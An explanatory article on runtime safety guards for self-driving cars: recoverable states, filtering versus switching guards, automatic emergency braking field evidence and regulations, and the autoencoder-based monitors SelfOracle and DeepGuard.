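# Runtime safety guards for self-driving vehicles: how they enforce safety properties and act before a violation

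## What a safety guard is and why it can act early

A runtime safety guard is a component that runs beside a self-driving system, monitors it, and changes its commands so that stated properties, such as "no collision" or "stay in the lane", keep holding. Unlike testing and proof, which happen before release, the guard assesses the current situation many times a second while the vehicle is driving. Engineers in aviation and robotics build the same kind of component under other names, including run time assurance, safety filter and shield. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which one controller is designed for performance and a separate mechanism passes its commands through unaltered unless they endanger safety.

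Guards are appealing largely because they can be far simpler than the driving software they guard. That software now relies heavily on neural networks, and engineers can rarely prove that a large network will behave safely in every situation. They may be able to prove this for the guard, and they don't need to repeat the proof each time they update the network. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a guard raises confidence in a system but does not justify using an untrustworthy controller.

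### The driving system and where a guard can sit

The driving system is the software that perceives the road, plans a path and controls the vehicle. In the traditional design, it has four modules that run in sequence. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects with positions, headings and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go. Planning produces the planned trajectory, which is the positions and speeds the vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. Control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A guard can read any of these outputs. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a learned monitor that combines detected obstacles, the planned trajectory and the control commands to predict failures of the whole system.

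A guard can read data anywhere in the chain, but intervening makes most sense at two points. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate after planning, which screens each plan and triggers replanning when it rejects one, and another after control, which corrects commands as a last resort. The paper is about robots in general, but the same layout works for cars. A guard that checks the plan can inspect several seconds of intended driving, but it has to assume that the vehicle will follow the plan. Checking the commands instead covers everything that reaches the wheels and brakes, but the guard then has to predict for itself what will happen next.

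*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes an industry-wide shift from the four-module chain to end-to-end models, which turn camera images and navigation data directly into a trajectory. Such a model exposes fewer intermediate results for a guard to check, but it still produces a trajectory, and commercial designs place their guards there. Waymo, a robotaxi company, has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories from its generative driving model. The model also outputs explicit objects and road layouts alongside its internal representations, partly so that other software can use them for validation. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes a similar pairing in the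 Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a conventional safety stack runs in parallel with an end-to-end driving system. NVIDIA's product material shows either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan going to control. These sources are evidence that companies build such guards, but not of how much the guards contribute, and Waymo's post gives no figure for how often its layer rejects a trajectory.

### Properties, monitors and guards

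A safety property states that something bad never happens. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, point out that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification in this technical sense, even though changing lanes is often acceptable. "Reach the destination" is not one, because it requires something good to happen eventually.

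By definition, a safety property that is broken during a drive stays broken. A car that drifts over the line and comes back has still left its lane. The violation is the moment the property breaks, so a component designed to preserve the property must act before then.

A runtime monitor checks a running system against a property and reports the result without changing what the system does. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor as something that "periodically evaluates the execution of a system" and raises an alert when the behaviour is undesirable. A safety guard is a runtime monitor that can also change or replace the driving system's commands. Many guards compute some measure of risk and intervene when it crosses a set threshold. Some have several thresholds, each with its own response. Emergency braking in ordinary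 cars, for example, can give a warning, then reduce speed, then brake hard. Each step in such a sequence is a guard level.

### Recoverable states

A guard that acted only after the "no collision" property was violated would be useless. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, for control engineering generally, that an action can break no constraint now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

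Researchers distinguish the states in which a safety constraint holds now from the smaller set of states from which some controller can keep it holding. States in the smaller set are recoverable, meaning that at least one manoeuvre still avoids every violation. Roboticists call the opposite an inevitable collision state. A guard tests whether the vehicle is about to leave the recoverable states, which happens before the violation, sometimes seconds before.

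Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle. The guard and the brakes together need 0.5 s before the car begins to slow, and it then decelerates at 6 m/s². With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 m + 33.3 m = 43.3 m.

A guard that can only brake must act by the time the obstacle is 43.3 m away. A passenger could not notice the difference between 44 m, where the car can still stop with less than a metre to spare, and 43 m, where it cannot stop in time. If the guard acts at 35 m, which is 8.3 m or about 0.4 s too late, the delay uses up 10 m and leaves 25 m for braking. The car then hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 6 × 25) = 10 m/s, half its original speed.

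The same numbers give a minimum warning time, the time between the guard's first alarm and the violation it predicts. At a constant 20 m/s the car covers 43.3 m in about 2.2 s, so an alarm less than 2.2 s before the predicted impact comes too late for braking alone. At 30 m/s the required distance rises to 90 m, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the car at 20 m/s needs 76.7 m, and a guard that still assumes 6 m/s² will act more than 30 m too late.

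Whether a state is recoverable also depends on which manoeuvres are available. The 43.3 m figure assumes that the vehicle can only brake. If the next lane is free, a swerve may still work when braking no longer does, so more states are recoverable.

In software, the guard runs this test as what Hobbs and colleagues call a probe step. It computes the state that would follow from the current state and the driving system's command, and checks that candidate state before letting the command through. Suppose the guard runs ten times a second and the car is 45 m from the obstacle, with a command to hold its speed. The candidate state is 43 m from the obstacle, which is outside the recoverable states. The guard rejects the command while the car is still at 45 m and can still stop.

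A guard can check the candidate state in two ways. For simple systems, engineers can work out the boundary in advance, as the formula above does, so the guard only has to compare numbers. Working out the boundary becomes intractable when the state has many variables. The guard can instead simulate an emergency manoeuvre from the candidate state and check whether it ends safely. This method handles changing surroundings better, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead the simulation runs.

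The simulated manoeuvre must end somewhere the vehicle can remain indefinitely, which for a road vehicle usually means at rest in a safe place. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as recoverable under a given backup policy if the policy, started there, breaks no constraint for a fixed time T and by then has brought the system into a region where the policy can keep it. The set of states recoverable by one fixed manoeuvre leaves out those that only another manoeuvre could rescue, so a guard that relies on this set will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. It will not intervene too late, provided its model of the vehicle and the surroundings is right.

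### Filtering and switching

Guards differ in what they do when the test fails. A switching guard hands the vehicle to a backup controller, a simpler and more trusted controller that takes over when the guard judges the main one unsafe. The Simplex architecture is the classic example. A filtering guard keeps the driving system in charge and corrects its command by as little as possible. If u_des is the command from the driving system, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

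minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all available commands u that keep the vehicle within the recoverable states.

If u_des already satisfies the condition, the guard leaves it unchanged. In the stopping example, a switching guard does nothing until the car reaches the boundary, then brakes at the full 6 m/s². A filtering guard can limit how fast the car approaches the boundary, so mild braking begins earlier and builds up.

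Switching is easier to build and check than filtering, but it is abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues describe "chatter", in which control jumps back and forth between the two controllers near the boundary, wearing out actuators and jolting passengers. One remedy is a latched guard, which keeps the backup controller in charge until a release condition holds, such as the vehicle reaching a particular configuration. Filtering avoids most of the chatter but requires more computation and more mathematics. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that advanced designs typically combine the two, filtering small deviations and switching only when no acceptable correction of the original command exists.

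Filters and switches that rely on a backup manoeuvre can also intervene unnecessarily. In their comparison of three such designs, Kim, Menon and colleagues observe that the guard checks whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, not whether the driving system would have been safe if left alone. For example, if a car about to cross a clear junction entered and then braked, it would stop in the path of crossing traffic. A guard that only considers "one more step, then brake" therefore stops the car at the line, even though carrying on would have been safe. A method called Model Predictive Shielding uses this one-step test. Another method, gatekeeper, searches over later switching times and can find that "continue for three seconds, then brake" ends safely on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the original command unchanged in every state where Model Predictive Shielding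 does, and in their examples it does so in more states. The gain depends on how far ahead gatekeeper searches.

### Three sources of foresight

To act early, a guard needs a way to anticipate trouble. One option is a physical worst-case model, which combines equations of motion with bounds on what the vehicle and other road users can do. The stopping-distance formula is a simple example, and the minimum distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety extend the same reasoning to moving traffic. Such a model can support a guarantee, but only as far as its assumptions hold. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an icy road that neither the driving system nor the guard has in its model. Worst-case reasoning can also make a vehicle so cautious that it hardly moves, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. The exact calculation also becomes impractical at around five state variables unless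 engineers simplify the problem.

A guard can look ahead with little extra computation because the driving system has already planned the vehicle's trajectory for the next few seconds. The guard can check that trajectory against the rules before the vehicle follows it. But the plan and the guard may share the same mistake. If perception has missed a pedestrian and the guard uses the same list of objects, the guard will not flag a trajectory that passes through the pedestrian.

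The remaining source is statistical warning signs, which are patterns that have tended to come before failures in earlier driving or in simulation, such as unfamiliar camera images or odd combinations of signals between modules. They can catch problems that nobody wrote into a physical model, but they give no guarantee, and the evidence for them is mixed. *Drive the Thoughts* tests monitors that raise an alarm when a driving model's written reasoning disagrees with its trajectory. False alarms were common, and some unsafe trajectories agreed with the reasoning. The paper concludes that checking for inconsistency is not enough for a complete safety monitor.

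A guard can act early only if the danger is observable, there is time to act, and a safe action exists. It cannot observe a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, but it can partly compensate by assuming someone is there and limiting the vehicle's speed. When another car cuts in too close, there may be no time to stop behind it. Zheng and colleagues state the limit formally: if the danger is detected only after the vehicle has entered the set of states from which failure is inevitable, no reaction can prevent the failure. Stopping is not always safe either, and the same review notes that an emergency manoeuvre can itself cause a collision when other drivers do not behave as the model assumes.

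### Acting early or acting late

A guard that intervened at the slightest sign of danger would have more room to stop the car, but it would also cause more false alarms, which are alarms or interventions when no violation would have followed. In the stopping example, a guard that acted at 110 m could stop the car at a gentle 2 m/s², but the car would still be 5.5 s from the obstacle. In most such cases the driving system would have braked by itself or the obstacle would have moved off, so the guard would have slowed the car unnecessarily. A guard that waits until 43.3 m avoids nearly all of those interventions, but it must then brake fully and has no allowance for a misjudged distance or a wet road.

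The best-documented attempt to settle this balance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Its developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used these flights to set a limit for nuisance recoveries. An automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 s before it would be too late. One pilot said that if the system pulled up even once without need, pilots would probably switch it off and lose all its protection. By contrast, designers of lift doors can accept many more false alarms, because failing to detect a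 person in the doorway is much worse than reopening for no reason.

*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) measures this trade-off in driving. An end-to-end driving model had incidents in 103 of 3,625 simulated scenes. A first set of safeguards reduced incidents to 90 but also lowered the mean driving score from 0.936 to 0.924. A revised version, with a new trajectory decoder and six targeted checks, cut incidents to 57 and brought the score back to 0.933. Later changes to how the car starts and creeps forward raised the score to 0.945, with 58 incidents. Some of the improvement came from the driving model rather than the guard, so the figures do not isolate the effect of better checks, but they do suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. Moving a threshold reduces either false alarms or missed dangers at the expense of the other, whereas a test that separates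 dangerous situations from harmless ones more accurately can reduce both. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly describes a good monitor as one that raises safety without making the system less available.

### When only reaction is possible

Reactive recovery is a response that starts only after a fault, hazard or misbehaviour has appeared, and tries to bring the vehicle back to normal driving. It is the only option when the trouble gives no usable sign beforehand. A tyre bursts, a sensor goes dark, a software process crashes. Zheng and colleagues find that designers deal with internal faults of this kind mostly by reacting, while uncertainty about other road users increasingly calls for planning ahead. (Their use of "reactive" is wider, and also takes in guards that filter commands once a hazard is known.)

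After a serious fault, normal driving may be impossible. The aim is then to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. One reviewed system, a "blind safe stop", uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors to stop a car that has lost all external positioning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design that alerts a remote control centre and passes control to a human operator when the vehicle cannot resolve the problem itself.

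A guard can react after a fault and still prevent a violation if the vehicle is in a recoverable state. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On the road, too, the outcome of a sudden fault depends a good deal on how the car was driving just before it. If the cameras fail while the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry, a backup controller that brakes at once, with the delay and deceleration assumed above, will stop the car in time from 60 m away but not from 40 m.

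## Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most common safety guard on the road. It monitors the road ahead with cameras, radar or both, warns the driver when a collision is close, and brakes if the driver does too little. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety research institute, reports that carmakers now fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States. People drive most of these vehicles, so AEB usually checks a human's driving rather than an automated system's.

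### How staged braking works

AEB decides when to act mainly by time to collision (TTC), which is the gap to the object ahead divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed.

A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind a lorry at 10 m/s closes the gap at 15 m/s. When the gap is 60 m, the time to collision (TTC) is 4 s.

As the TTC falls, the system moves through up to three guard levels. It first gives a forward-collision warning, a sound and a symbol meant to make the driver brake or steer at once. It then applies partial braking, or brake support if the driver is pressing the pedal too lightly. Finally, it brakes fully. Manufacturers choose their own thresholds, and some systems go straight from the warning to hard braking.

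Suppose the thresholds for the car behind the lorry are 2.5 s, 1.7 s and 1.0 s. The warning sounds at a gap of 37.5 m. If the driver does nothing, partial braking at 3 m/s² begins 0.8 s later, at 25.5 m. After one second of this the closing speed has dropped to 12 m/s and the gap to 12 m, so the TTC is 1.0 s and full braking begins. At 9 m/s², which a dry road allows, the car needs another 12² ÷ (2 × 9) = 8 m to match the lorry's speed. It ends up 4 m behind the lorry. (The example ignores the fraction of a second that the brakes take to build up pressure.)

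The same thresholds would not work at every speed, because the minimum warning time for braking alone grows with the closing speed v:

TTC needed = t + v/(2a),

where t and a are the delay and deceleration, as in the stopping-distance formula. With a = 9 m/s² and no delay, a car closing at 15 m/s needs 0.83 s. At 80 km/h it needs 1.23 s, and at 100 km/h 1.54 s. A system that waited for a TTC of 1.0 s before braking could not avoid a stationary car at any speed above 65 km/h.

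TTC also assumes that both vehicles hold their speed. Two cars driving 12 m apart at 80 km/h have no closing speed, so their TTC is infinite. If the front car suddenly brakes at half the acceleration of gravity (0.5 g) and the rear car keeps its speed, the TTC one second later is 1.95 s, but the cars will collide only 1.2 s after that. A guard that also estimates the front car's deceleration can respond sooner.

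### Field evidence on crashes

The largest field study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 from nine manufacturers. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched the vehicles' equipment records to police crash reports from 16 states, which included 7.7 million of the vehicles.

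Police reports do not show how far each car had driven, so a simple count of crashes could not separate safer cars from cars that people drive less. PARTS used a method called quasi-induced exposure to get round this. For cars with and without AEB, it compared how often they ran into the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle ran into them from behind:

reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB).

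If cars without AEB rear-ended another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, and cars with AEB did so 51 times for every 100, the reduction would be 49%. A regression then adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

On this measure, AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1% (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries. PARTS suggests the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle. There were too few fatal crashes to analyse separately. The injury figures also combine crashes AEB prevented with crashes it only made less severe.

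Newer systems reduced all front-to-rear crashes by more, 51.6% for model years 2021–2023 compared with 45.5% for 2015–2017, a statistically significant difference. For serious and fatal crashes, the reduction rose from 36.1% to 44.3%, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. New cars have fewer crashes regardless of AEB, and few recent cars lack it for comparison, so PARTS subtracted an estimate of the model-year effect. The benefit was smaller in bad weather, on poor road surfaces and for full-size pickups.

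The PARTS method assumes that AEB has no effect on how often other vehicles hit a car from behind. If sudden automatic braking caused more of those crashes, the method would overstate the benefit, though probably not by much. If AEB increased them by 5%, the true reduction would be about 47% instead of 49%. F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* describes an IIHS study that avoids this assumption by counting crashes per registered vehicle per year. Using crashes from 25 states between 2017 and 2020, the study found that AEB cut the rate at which pickups ran into other vehicles by 43%. The study covers only pickups, but its result is close enough to the PARTS estimate to suggest that the large PARTS effect is not due to its method.

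Pedestrians benefit much less. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 8.5% fewer injury crashes in which a single vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist head-on (confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). The estimated reduction for serious and fatal injuries was 10.0% (1.5% to 17.8%). PARTS found no statistically significant improvement in newer models.

Part of the difference is probably that the system has less time to react to a pedestrian. A car ahead in the same lane is usually visible for many seconds, whereas a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked vehicle. In one of the US track tests, a child-sized dummy emerges from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h. Based on the test's geometry, the dummy may be in view for only about 1.6 s before it reaches the middle of the approaching car's path. A car at 50 km/h needs almost 0.8 s of that for braking at 9 m/s², which leaves about 0.8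 s to detect the dummy, decide and build up brake pressure.

### Lane-departure warning and lane keeping

Every car with AEB in the PARTS study also had forward-collision warning, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the braking from that of the warning. Lane assistance allows a rough comparison of warning and intervention. Lane-departure warning is in effect a runtime monitor that alerts the driver when the car is drifting over a line. Lane-keeping assistance is a guard, because it also steers or brakes to bring the car back. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane.

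PARTS compared cars with these features to cars with none of them, counting crashes in which a single vehicle left the road:

| Equipment | All road-departure crashes | Moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% fewer (−0.5% to 4.7%) | 5% fewer (−0.7% to 9.4%) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5% fewer (3.1% to 7.4%) | 9% fewer (5.1% to 13.2%) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4% fewer (1.3% to 7.4%) | 11% fewer (4.9% to 15.9%) |

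The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Both intervals for the warning alone include zero, so it may have had no effect. The combinations with active steering had a small but statistically significant effect. These results fit the idea that intervening works better than warning, but the intervals overlap and the study does not establish a difference.

The lane figures may also understate what the technology can do, because PARTS knew which features the cars were built with but not whether they were on when the cars crashed. Earlier research found that drivers use lane keeping less than other assistance features. The comparison with cars hit from behind is also weaker for lane features, because road-departure crashes tend to happen on fast rural roads and rear-end crashes elsewhere.

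### What the regulations require

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, sets tests in which the car must not touch the target (current text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). Its international counterpart, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), permits a collision at reduced speed in the harder cases. The table gives the requirements for passenger cars. It uses the original 2020 text of the UN regulation, and later amendments have changed parts of that text.

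| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation No. 152, 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| Operating speeds, vehicle ahead | 10–145 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Operating speeds, pedestrian | 10–73 km/h | 20–60 km/h |
| Stationary car | No contact at 10–80 km/h, or at 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact up to 40 km/h; at 60 km/h, impact at no more than 35 km/h |
| Crossing pedestrian | No contact at 10–60 km/h, or 10–50 km/h if parked cars hide the pedestrian | No contact up to 30 km/h; at 60 km/h, impact at no more than 45 km/h |
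| Unwanted braking | Two track tests at 80 km/h | Manufacturer must show that the design minimises it |
| Off switch | None for ordinary drivers | Allowed, but AEB comes back on at the next start |

The US tests also cover a car ahead that is moving slowly or braking, and a pedestrian who is standing in the road or walking along it. Several of the pedestrian tests are run in the dark, with dipped and full beams. In the tests where the driver also brakes, a robot presses the pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 98 m to stop. Unless the warning comes at least 4.5 s before impact, AEB has to add more braking. This is the brake-support stage described above.

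In the first US test for unwanted braking, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which radar can mistake for an obstacle. In the second, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. AEB must not add 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver in either test. These tests are sensible, but they cover only two of the many situations that might confuse a sensor. The test procedure also excludes nearby bridges and overhead signs, and all the tests take place in dry weather with clean sensors.

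The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the no-contact requirement and later asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes the technical dispute. Carmakers wanted the rule to allow impacts at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. They pointed out that only one car in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario with a vehicle ahead, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. They also cited tests of three vehicles in which the TTC at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 s. At 40 km/h, a 0.15 s difference shifts the point where braking begins by 1.7 m.

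NHTSA refused both requests. It replied that the successful car cost less than the average new vehicle, and that systems were improving fast. In an IIHS test in which vehicles approached a stationary car at 70 km/h, the share that avoided it in every run had risen from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. These findings do not conflict with the earlier IIHS result, which covered one scenario at 70 km/h. The proposal is open to public comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the extension. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency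 Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the extension "an unnecessary delay".

### Unwanted braking and late thresholds

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes hard with nothing in the way. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. That is less than one complaint per thousand cars, but most drivers never file one. The complaints described braking while assistance features such as adaptive cruise control were on, so emergency braking may not have been the cause. In a clearer case from 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software fault could trigger false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking.

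Nobody has published a reliable fleet-wide rate of unwanted braking. In its November 2026 proposal, NHTSA asks the public for data on false activations and on the danger of unexpected braking.

A guard has to be very selective about when it brakes because it checks the road so often. If it checks ten times a second for an hour a day, it makes about 13 million checks a year. If one check in ten million wrongly triggered the brakes, the car would brake for no reason about once a year, and many drivers go for years without a real emergency.

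Waiting is the simplest way to reduce these errors. As the gap closes, the sensors get a better view of the object, and the guard can rule out more of the harmless explanations for the car's approach, such as a driver about to change lanes. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s at any speed, but the time needed for braking grows with speed. With the 9 m/s² used earlier, a car closing on a stationary vehicle at more than about 58 km/h must start braking to stop in time while the driver can still steer round it. A guard that always braked in time would therefore sometimes brake for drivers who were about to steer round the vehicle safely.

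The UN regulation tells manufacturers to avoid automatic braking "in situations where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". It also warns that false braking could lead drivers to switch the system off, a concern that also shaped the F-16's ground-collision system. The impact speeds permitted by the regulation allow AEB to brake late. On a dry road, a car braking close to the limit of its tyres needs only about 10 m to slow from 60 to 35 km/h, so it can start braking about 0.6 s before it would have hit the target. By then the car is no longer in a recoverable state unless the driver swerves, and AEB can only soften the impact. Slowing the car still helps a lot, because at 35 km/h it has about a third of the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h.

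FMVSS 127 gives manufacturers less freedom to delay braking. It does not prescribe when braking must begin, but a car that has to stop short of a stationary target from 80 km/h must start braking at a TTC of at least 1.2 s. If the starting point varies between runs, the manufacturer has to aim for an even earlier one to pass every time. Earlier braking causes more false alarms, so the carmakers' objection has some merit.

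### From human drivers to driverless cars

The field studies show that a guard with a narrow task can prevent about half of one common type of crash, even if it acts only in the last second or two. It has done so in ordinary traffic, across many makes of car, and with little information about what the driver intends.

The 49% reduction is relative to human drivers, who often hit the car in front because they are distracted, tired or following too closely, so it does not show how much AEB would add to a driverless car. A driving system that keeps its distance and never looks away should have fewer of these crashes for AEB to prevent. Its remaining crashes may come from perception errors, which a guard using the same cameras and software would probably share. A distracted human driver and a radar, by contrast, seldom fail for the same reason.

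The stages would also have to change. A warning is no use in a car with no driver, unless it goes to the planning software or a remote operator. The UN regulation allows drivers to cancel a mistaken stop by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless car has nobody to do this. Developers do not always keep the factory system running alongside their own software. Uber had disabled it on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

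AEB in an ordinary car acts late partly because it cannot determine whether the driver is about to steer round an obstacle. A guard in a driverless car can read the planned trajectory. It can let the car continue if the plan passes the obstacle with enough room, or begin braking gently several seconds before AEB normally would if the plan leads to a collision.

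## SelfOracle and DeepGuard: guards triggered by unfamiliar camera images

Emergency braking depends on a measured gap and a closing speed, but the simplest end-to-end driving models provide neither. They take a camera image and output a steering angle, with no list of objects or planned trajectory for a guard to check. Two research systems, SelfOracle and DeepGuard, check the camera image instead. A neural network is more likely to make mistakes on images unlike those it was trained on, so both systems measure how unfamiliar each new image is and raise an alarm when the measure crosses a threshold. SelfOracle is a runtime monitor, while DeepGuard is a safety guard with three levels, the last of which stops the car.

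### Reconstruction error and the threshold

Both systems use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The developers train it only on images from normal driving. It then rebuilds a sunny road well and a snowy road at night badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is the reconstruction error. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the paper that introduced SelfOracle, calculate it as

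e = Σ (x − x′)² / (W × H × C),

where x is the value of a pixel in the original, x′ is its value in the rebuilt image, and the sum runs over the image's width W, height H and colour channels C.

The error varies even in normal driving, so the guard needs a threshold that normal images seldom exceed. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. This is a curve for quantities that are never negative and sometimes much larger than usual. They then choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and calculate the threshold

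θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(e) is the probability that a normal image has an error of e or less. In their example the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean error of 15 ÷ 392 = 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 5% of normal images puts the threshold at about 0.056. Accepting them on only 1% raises it to about 0.065.

The method's main attraction is that developers can set this threshold without examples of failures, since nobody can list every unexpected condition in advance. But ε describes only normal conditions, so it does not determine what share of dangerous situations the threshold will catch or how often harmless rain will trigger an alarm.

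A single odd frame could also push the error over the threshold, so SelfOracle averages the error over the last few images before comparing it with the threshold.

### How SelfOracle performed

The researchers tested SelfOracle in Udacity's simple driving simulator on three tracks (lake, jungle and mountain). Three neural networks steered the car: NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and two publicly available models, Epoch and Chauffeur. All three learned from laps driven in sunny weather at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). The researchers then ran 72 simulations of two laps each, most with darkness, rain, snow or fog that built up and eased off over 60 seconds. They counted a misbehaviour whenever the car left the road or hit something.

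The researchers scored the alarms afterwards on recorded images, so the alarms never affected the car. An alarm counted as correct only if it came during a window of about 3 s that ended more than 4 s before the misbehaviour, because the researchers reserved the last 4 s for countermeasures. With the 0.5 s delay and 6 m/s² braking of the earlier stopping example, a car at 30 mph needs an alarm only 1.6 s ahead, so a correct alarm would have left ample time to stop.

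With the 5% setting, the best autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 misbehaviours, or 77%. With the 1% setting it predicted 294, or 56%. DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each new image with a sample of the training images, predicted 33% with the 5% setting.

In sunny conditions, SelfOracle's false-alarm rate was close to the chosen value. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of the 3 s windows at the 5% setting, or roughly one a minute, and in 0.2% at the 1% setting, or about one every 25 minutes. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate, but its results table shows 4.6% at the setting that produced the 77%. False alarms were more common in the altered weather and light, where they made up 1,027 of the 1,432 alarms (72%) at the 5% setting.

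The paper's main result is that SelfOracle can predict misbehaviour up to 6 s ahead. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers required earlier alarms. They caution against overinterpreting this, because they had designed the bad weather to build up gradually, so the images were often unfamiliar long before the car left the road. This kind of monitor would have far less time to raise an alarm if the car came out of a tunnel into heavy snow.

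### DeepGuard's three levels

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) keeps this way of detecting trouble and adds a response. Its two safety properties are that the vehicle must follow the centre of the lane and must not collide. The idea of enforcing them at runtime comes from Safety Guard, an earlier design that corrects a system's outputs. DeepGuard lets the steering model control the vehicle while the reconstruction error is low, and overrides the model in steps as the error rises.

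| Guard level | Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.059 | Wait for the conditions to pass; above 0.055, warn the human driver of a lane departure |
| 2 | 0.059 to 0.069 | Also reduce speed |
| 3 | 0.069 and above | Brake to an emergency stop, then hand control to the human driver |

The paper calls the waiting stage "self-healing". The guard does nothing during this stage, and the car drives normally again once it has passed through a hazard such as a short patch of fog. At Level 3, the guard disengages the automated mode after the stop so the car does not set off again by itself. The human then drives it out of the hazardous area before automated driving resumes.

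Hussain and colleagues based the steps on what they observed in the simulator. The car started to drift from the centre of the lane at errors above 0.05, and most collisions happened above 0.069. The paper also uses 0.05 as its accepted false-alarm rate, which is a different quantity from the error. On the gamma curve from SelfOracle's example, about 12% of normal images would have an error above 0.05.

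The steps are close together. On the same curve, the error in normal driving has a standard deviation of about 0.010, which is as wide as the entire Level 2 range. If DeepGuard's errors vary by a similar amount, ordinary fluctuation could take the car from a warning to an emergency stop, although averaging over several images would reduce the risk.

The levels also don't depend on speed. This matters little in a simulator where the car drives at up to 30 mph. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car with the same brakes and delay would need an alarm 3 s ahead instead of 1.6 s, but DeepGuard would still brake only when the error reached the same level.

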